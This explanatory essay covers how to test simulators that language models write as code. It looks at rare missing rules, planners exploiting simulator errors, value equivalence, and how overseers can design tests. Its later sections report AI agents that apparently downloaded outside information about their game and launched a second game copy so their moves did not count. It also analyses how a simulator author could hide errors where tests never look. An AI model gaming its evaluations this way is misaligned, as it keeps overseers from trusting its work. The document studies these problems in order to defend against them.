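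Code also stays accurate over many steps. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn the written rules of three small worlds, such as a hospital triage queue, into programs. The programs gave the right state at every step of all 24 runs, each 20 steps long. When the same language model predicted one state at a time from the same rules, its errors added up, and it got none of the 24 runs completely right.

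This comparison doesn't include large neural simulators, or worlds whose rules nobody can write down. The check that a program had to pass was also fairly weak. It confirmed that the program ran and met some conditions declared in advance. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a smaller language model, every program passed the check, although none got all the rules right.

### A rule that random games seldom need

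Aguilar Martín's simulator passed its test despite a missing rule, then lost more games than it won. It simulated a small relative of chess, played on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Under the missing rule, if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random players usually lose a general long before then, so the rule decides only 2.5% of their games, compared with about half the games between competent planners.

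The main measurement used a handwritten simulator that lacked only this rule. Such a simulator gets a perfect score on any sample of random games in which the rule doesn't come up. A planner with the true rules scored 0.495 against an identical opponent, counting a draw as half a win. With the incomplete simulator, it scored 0.404.

GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 simulators from a rulebook without the rule. Nine passed the test, and planners that used them scored 0.345 on average. The test samples for all nine happened to contain no game that the rule had decided. The test rejected all ten simulators whose samples did contain such a game.

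Examples didn't repair the simulators. Aguilar Martín gave language models up to 54 real moves that showed the rule, and they still left it out. In another run, the error messages included the correct result beside the simulator's wrong one, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule. When the rulebook stated the rule, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt. Rodionov's agent worked out rules from observation alone, so language models can do this in some settings. This may be harder when they have a rulebook that looks complete. Claude Sonnet examined some of the mismatches and concluded that its program already matched the specification.

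This is a single-author study of small games. Aguilar Martín chose the rule because it was rare in random play and important in good play. Such rules were hard to find. Among six other rules, every one that mattered a lot to a good player also decided at least 12% of random games, far too many for the test to miss. On small games with complete rulebooks, simulators that passed the test were also right in the planner's games. For noughts and crosses, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect a planner. The study shows that this failure can happen, but gives little idea of how often it does.

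### How many tests are enough?

Aguilar Martín puts the risk into a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

N is the number of random games in the test. *Rarity* is the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule, so a rarer rule has a lower figure. The chance that all N games miss the rule is (1 − rarity)^N. *Play cost* is how much the planner's score drops if its simulator lacks the rule, which is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091 in the chess-like game. With 20 test games, the danger is

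0.091 × 0.975²⁰ = 0.091 × 0.60 ≈ 0.055

The table compares this rule with one that has the same cost but comes up in only one random game in a thousand.

| Test games | Chance of missing a 2.5% rule | Danger | Chance of missing a 0.1% rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 | 98% | 0.089 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 | 90% | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 0.000 | 37% | 0.033 |

To cut the chance of a miss to 5%, the overseer needs a number of test cases equal to about 3 divided by the fraction of cases in which the error shows up. That is 120 games for the first rule and 3,000 for the second. If a fault at the reservoir shows up on one day in a thousand, the operator needs more than eight years of daily records. Storms come in clusters, so the days aren't independent and even eight years may be too few.

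An overseer who doesn't know which rule is missing can't know how rare it is or how much harm its omission would cause, so they can't use the formula to calculate how dangerous a particular simulator is. The formula is more useful for planning a test, because the operator can decide which omissions would be intolerable, estimate how often each would show up, and choose N accordingly. The formula also assumes that an author includes every rule that appears in its data, which the failed repairs show is too optimistic.

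### A simulator that passed and lost every game

The missing rule made the planner lose somewhat more often. Aguilar Martín also designed a game, Beacon, in which a simulator passes its test but a planner using it never wins. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. On each of eight turns, a player has one safe move, which depends on the player's type, and any other move loses at once. In the final round, the players guess each other's type, which their earlier moves have revealed. Competent players always reach the final round, but two random players reach it in only one game in 65,536.

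Aguilar Martín wrote the faulty simulator by hand. It reverses the inference about the opponent's type, but only in the final round. It passed a test of 2,000 random games, with no mismatches in 8,156 checks. Two planners with correct simulators always draw, but a planner that used the faulty one lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct one.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules was enough to make the faulty simulator fail the test, with four mismatches in 8,190 checks. With random games alone, the test would have needed almost 200,000 games for a 95% chance of catching the fault.

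The reservoir operator can't copy this directly, because nobody has a planner that knows the true rules of the reservoir. The closest substitute is to ask experienced operators which situations a skilled controller would get into, then create those situations at the real gate where that is safe. The simulator under test shouldn't be used to choose the situations, because a planner that follows a faulty simulator may avoid the states where the simulator is wrong, like the operator who never opened the gate at high water.

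A test also has to check the right outputs. In a version of noughts and crosses where neither player can see the centre square, Aguilar Martín left the hidden square out of the rulebook. The resulting simulator got full marks on a test that scored only the moves, but it was right about what a player could see in only 2% of cases. Similarly, a reservoir simulator could be right about the water but wrong about what the gauge shows during a power cut.

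### Why planners are drawn to errors

A planner tries many plans in the simulator and keeps the one with the best predicted result. It is therefore likely to choose a plan that the simulator overrates, but it often loses little when the simulator underrates one, because it picks another. Suppose a simulator is right about 990 plans and greatly overrates the other ten. A test on random plans would measure about 99% accuracy, but the planner will almost certainly choose one of the ten. A verifier that used the same simulator could approve that plan, as with the emergency drain that was never built.

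Researchers in reinforcement learning call this *model exploitation*. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for example, a robot arm had to pick up a cube, and the learned simulator predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search could not have solved this, because the search was already finding what the simulator rated highly.

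*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. The theorem assumes that *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, can vary continuously. For example, the operator might open the gate with any probability at each water level. Under this assumption, any simulator that gives policies different scores either ranks them all in their true order or ranks at least one pair backwards.

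The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a small change improves the results in the simulator but worsens them in reality, the simulator ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no such change exists, the ranking by simulated results must be identical to the ranking by real results. The theorem still holds if the operator considers only policies that are close to the best.

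Some of these reversals are too small to matter, and the paper limits their size. Let δ be the largest error the simulator makes about the probabilities of the next state, in any state and for any action. Let H be roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks, and let each step earn between 0 and 1 point. If the simulator prefers one policy by more than

δ × H²

then reality can't prefer the other policy by more than that. With δ = 0.001 and ten steps, the limit is 0.1 points out of a possible 10. With a hundred steps it is 10 points out of 100, so short plans are safer.

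δ is the model's worst error anywhere, so it can be large even when average accuracy is good. If deterministic code is wrong in just one state, δ equals 1 and the limit is useless. The result is therefore hard to apply to code world models, even ones that pass nearly every test.

The usual remedies keep the planner close to what the simulator has seen. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, lists three:

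- train several simulators, so that their disagreements reveal where they are unreliable
- make only short predictions that start from real data
- subtract points from plans that enter uncertain territory

All of these give up improvements that lie beyond the data, and none removes the problem completely. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that keeping the search near the actions of an existing robot controller reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

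Exploitation isn't always serious, though. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores on a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and found only small differences. It attributes this to predicting only a short way ahead and making a new plan at every step. An operator who sets the gate each day can similarly correct mistakes, but an engineer who uses a simulator to choose the height of a dam can't.

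Another approach is to let the planner find the simulator's errors and then correct them. For the robot arm, the researchers ran the planner, added its failed attempts to the training data, and retrained both the simulator and the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one simulator and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another. The researchers leave open the question of when exploitation will return. The method also works only where people can tolerate the planner's failures.

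*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) avoids real failures by using judgments of simulated ones. A person sees two short simulated episodes and says which is more physically realistic. Most questions are about situations where the simulator is uncertain. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such judgments raised the simulator's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A program with access to the true rules stood in for the human judges, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would judge.

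Several of these remedies require the overseer to know where the simulator is uncertain, which ordinary code doesn't indicate. The overseer could have several AI systems write simulators independently and examine the situations where the simulators' predictions differ. But that wouldn't reveal a rule missing from the rulebook that all the systems used. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, all 120 simulators lacked the same rule.

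### Judging a simulator by its plans

Aguilar Martín recommends checking simulators on the states a planner visits, or judging them directly by how well the planner plays. Judging by play catches the omission in the chess-like game, because the planner's score falls to 0.404. The advice draws on 2020 work by Lambert and colleagues, who used the term *objective mismatch* to describe how the model that predicts best may not lead to the best decisions.

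A model can therefore lead to good decisions and still be false. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues explain why in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A common kind of planner uses its model only for one calculation, the *Bellman update*, which adds the immediate reward to the average worth of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same result in this calculation for every policy and every measure of worth under consideration. The planner will then make the same decisions with either model.

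Suppose the operator is thinking of keeping the gate shut tomorrow:

| | True model | False model |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's level | 40 or 60, equally likely | Always 50 |
| Average worth, if worth equals the level | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the level passes 55 | 50% | 0% |

A planner whose only goal is to store water will make the same choice with either model, with equally good results. But someone who reads the false model will think the water can't reach 55, and may put a campsite there.

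Grimm and colleagues see value equivalence as an advantage, because a model of limited size shouldn't use its capacity on details that don't affect decisions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. That makes sense for a model that only a planner will use, but it is a poor basis for one that people will read to learn how the world works.

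A world model can also be a poor basis for new plans. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) studied a game-playing system from DeepMind that trains its model specifically for planning. The researchers saved copies of the model at various stages of training and used each copy to predict how well the system's policies from different stages would perform. Each copy was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, although the pattern was less clear in one game. An operator who asks about an untried policy may therefore be relying on the model where it is least accurate.

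Rewarding success can even reinforce an error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a maze simulator that lets the player pass through a wall. People asked which of two simulated routes is better may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, but they will reject it if asked which is more realistic.

Grimm and colleagues also show that each additional policy or measure of worth rules out some false models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. In the reservoir example, asking about the chance of passing 55 is enough to expose the false model. With 100 possible water levels and two gate settings, determining the true probabilities takes two policies and 100 independent measures of worth. One way to choose the 100 measures is to ask for the chance of each level, so judging a model by its usefulness for every purpose amounts to checking its predictions directly.

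No overseer can test a model for every purpose, but the operator could at least score the simulator separately on flood risk, the town's water supply in August and safety on the banks.

### An author that knows how the tests are drawn

The omissions so far were accidents or deliberate demonstrations. But an author rewarded for getting its simulator accepted has a reason to be wrong only in situations the tests don't cover, so how rarely the tests cover an error is no longer a matter of luck. Suppose the test replays 1,000 days drawn at random from the reservoir's log, and the log has no day with a level above 95 and the power off. The simulator could predict anything for that situation and still pass. The chance of drawing such a day is zero, so the danger equals the full harm the error would cause, and a million more draws from the same log wouldn't reduce it. The author needn't intend to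 deceive anyone, because training could favour such simulators by rewarding those that pass.

AI agents seem to have already used information about their tests that they weren't supposed to have. When Rodionov audited earlier versions of the ARC-AGI-3 setup, one agent appeared to have downloaded outside material about its game. Another appeared to have started a second copy of the game, where moves didn't count against its score. Rodionov closed these gaps and discarded the affected results. Neither agent was hiding an error in a simulator, but both cases show that an overseer can't assume an AI will ignore what it can find out about a test.

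Aguilar Martín shows that if a simulator passes N random games drawn after its author submitted it, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/N of random games would reveal an error. For 2,000 games, this is 0.15%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the author saw the test games while writing the simulator. A weaker guarantee still applies, but it depends on the program's length. For a program of 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, it puts no limit on the error rate until the test has about 7,000 games.

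An author that knows what kind of games the overseer will draw can still write a model with an error that even fresh games are unlikely to reveal. The error in Beacon would appear in about 0.0015% of random games, well under the 0.15% that the guarantee allows, but it appears in every well-played game.

Testing every situation would catch any such error, even one the author chose after seeing the tests. In a tiny version of poker with 12 situations, 80 random games have a more than 99.7% chance of visiting all of them. A slightly larger version has 576 situations and takes about 27,000 games. Testing every situation isn't feasible for a reservoir, let alone an economy.

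An overseer who can't test everything can still keep the author from knowing what the tests will be. Suppose engineers list 50 rare situations but can stage only ten of them at the gate. If the author knows which ten, it can safely misrepresent any of the others. If the engineers pick the ten at random after the author submits its simulator, a false claim about one situation has a 20% chance of being caught. The author then loses on average by making that claim only if the penalty for being caught is more than four times the reward for getting away with it. The engineers should always test the few situations in which an error could destroy the dam, and choose the remaining tests at random.

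When a model is written as code, the overseer can also look for such errors with ordinary software tools that list every line no test has run. If the error in the Beacon simulator had been a special case for the final round, that line would almost certainly have been on the list after 2,000 random games. These tools can't reveal a missing rule, because there is no line to list. To notice the rule missing from the chess-like game, a reviewer would have to ask what happens after 100 moves.
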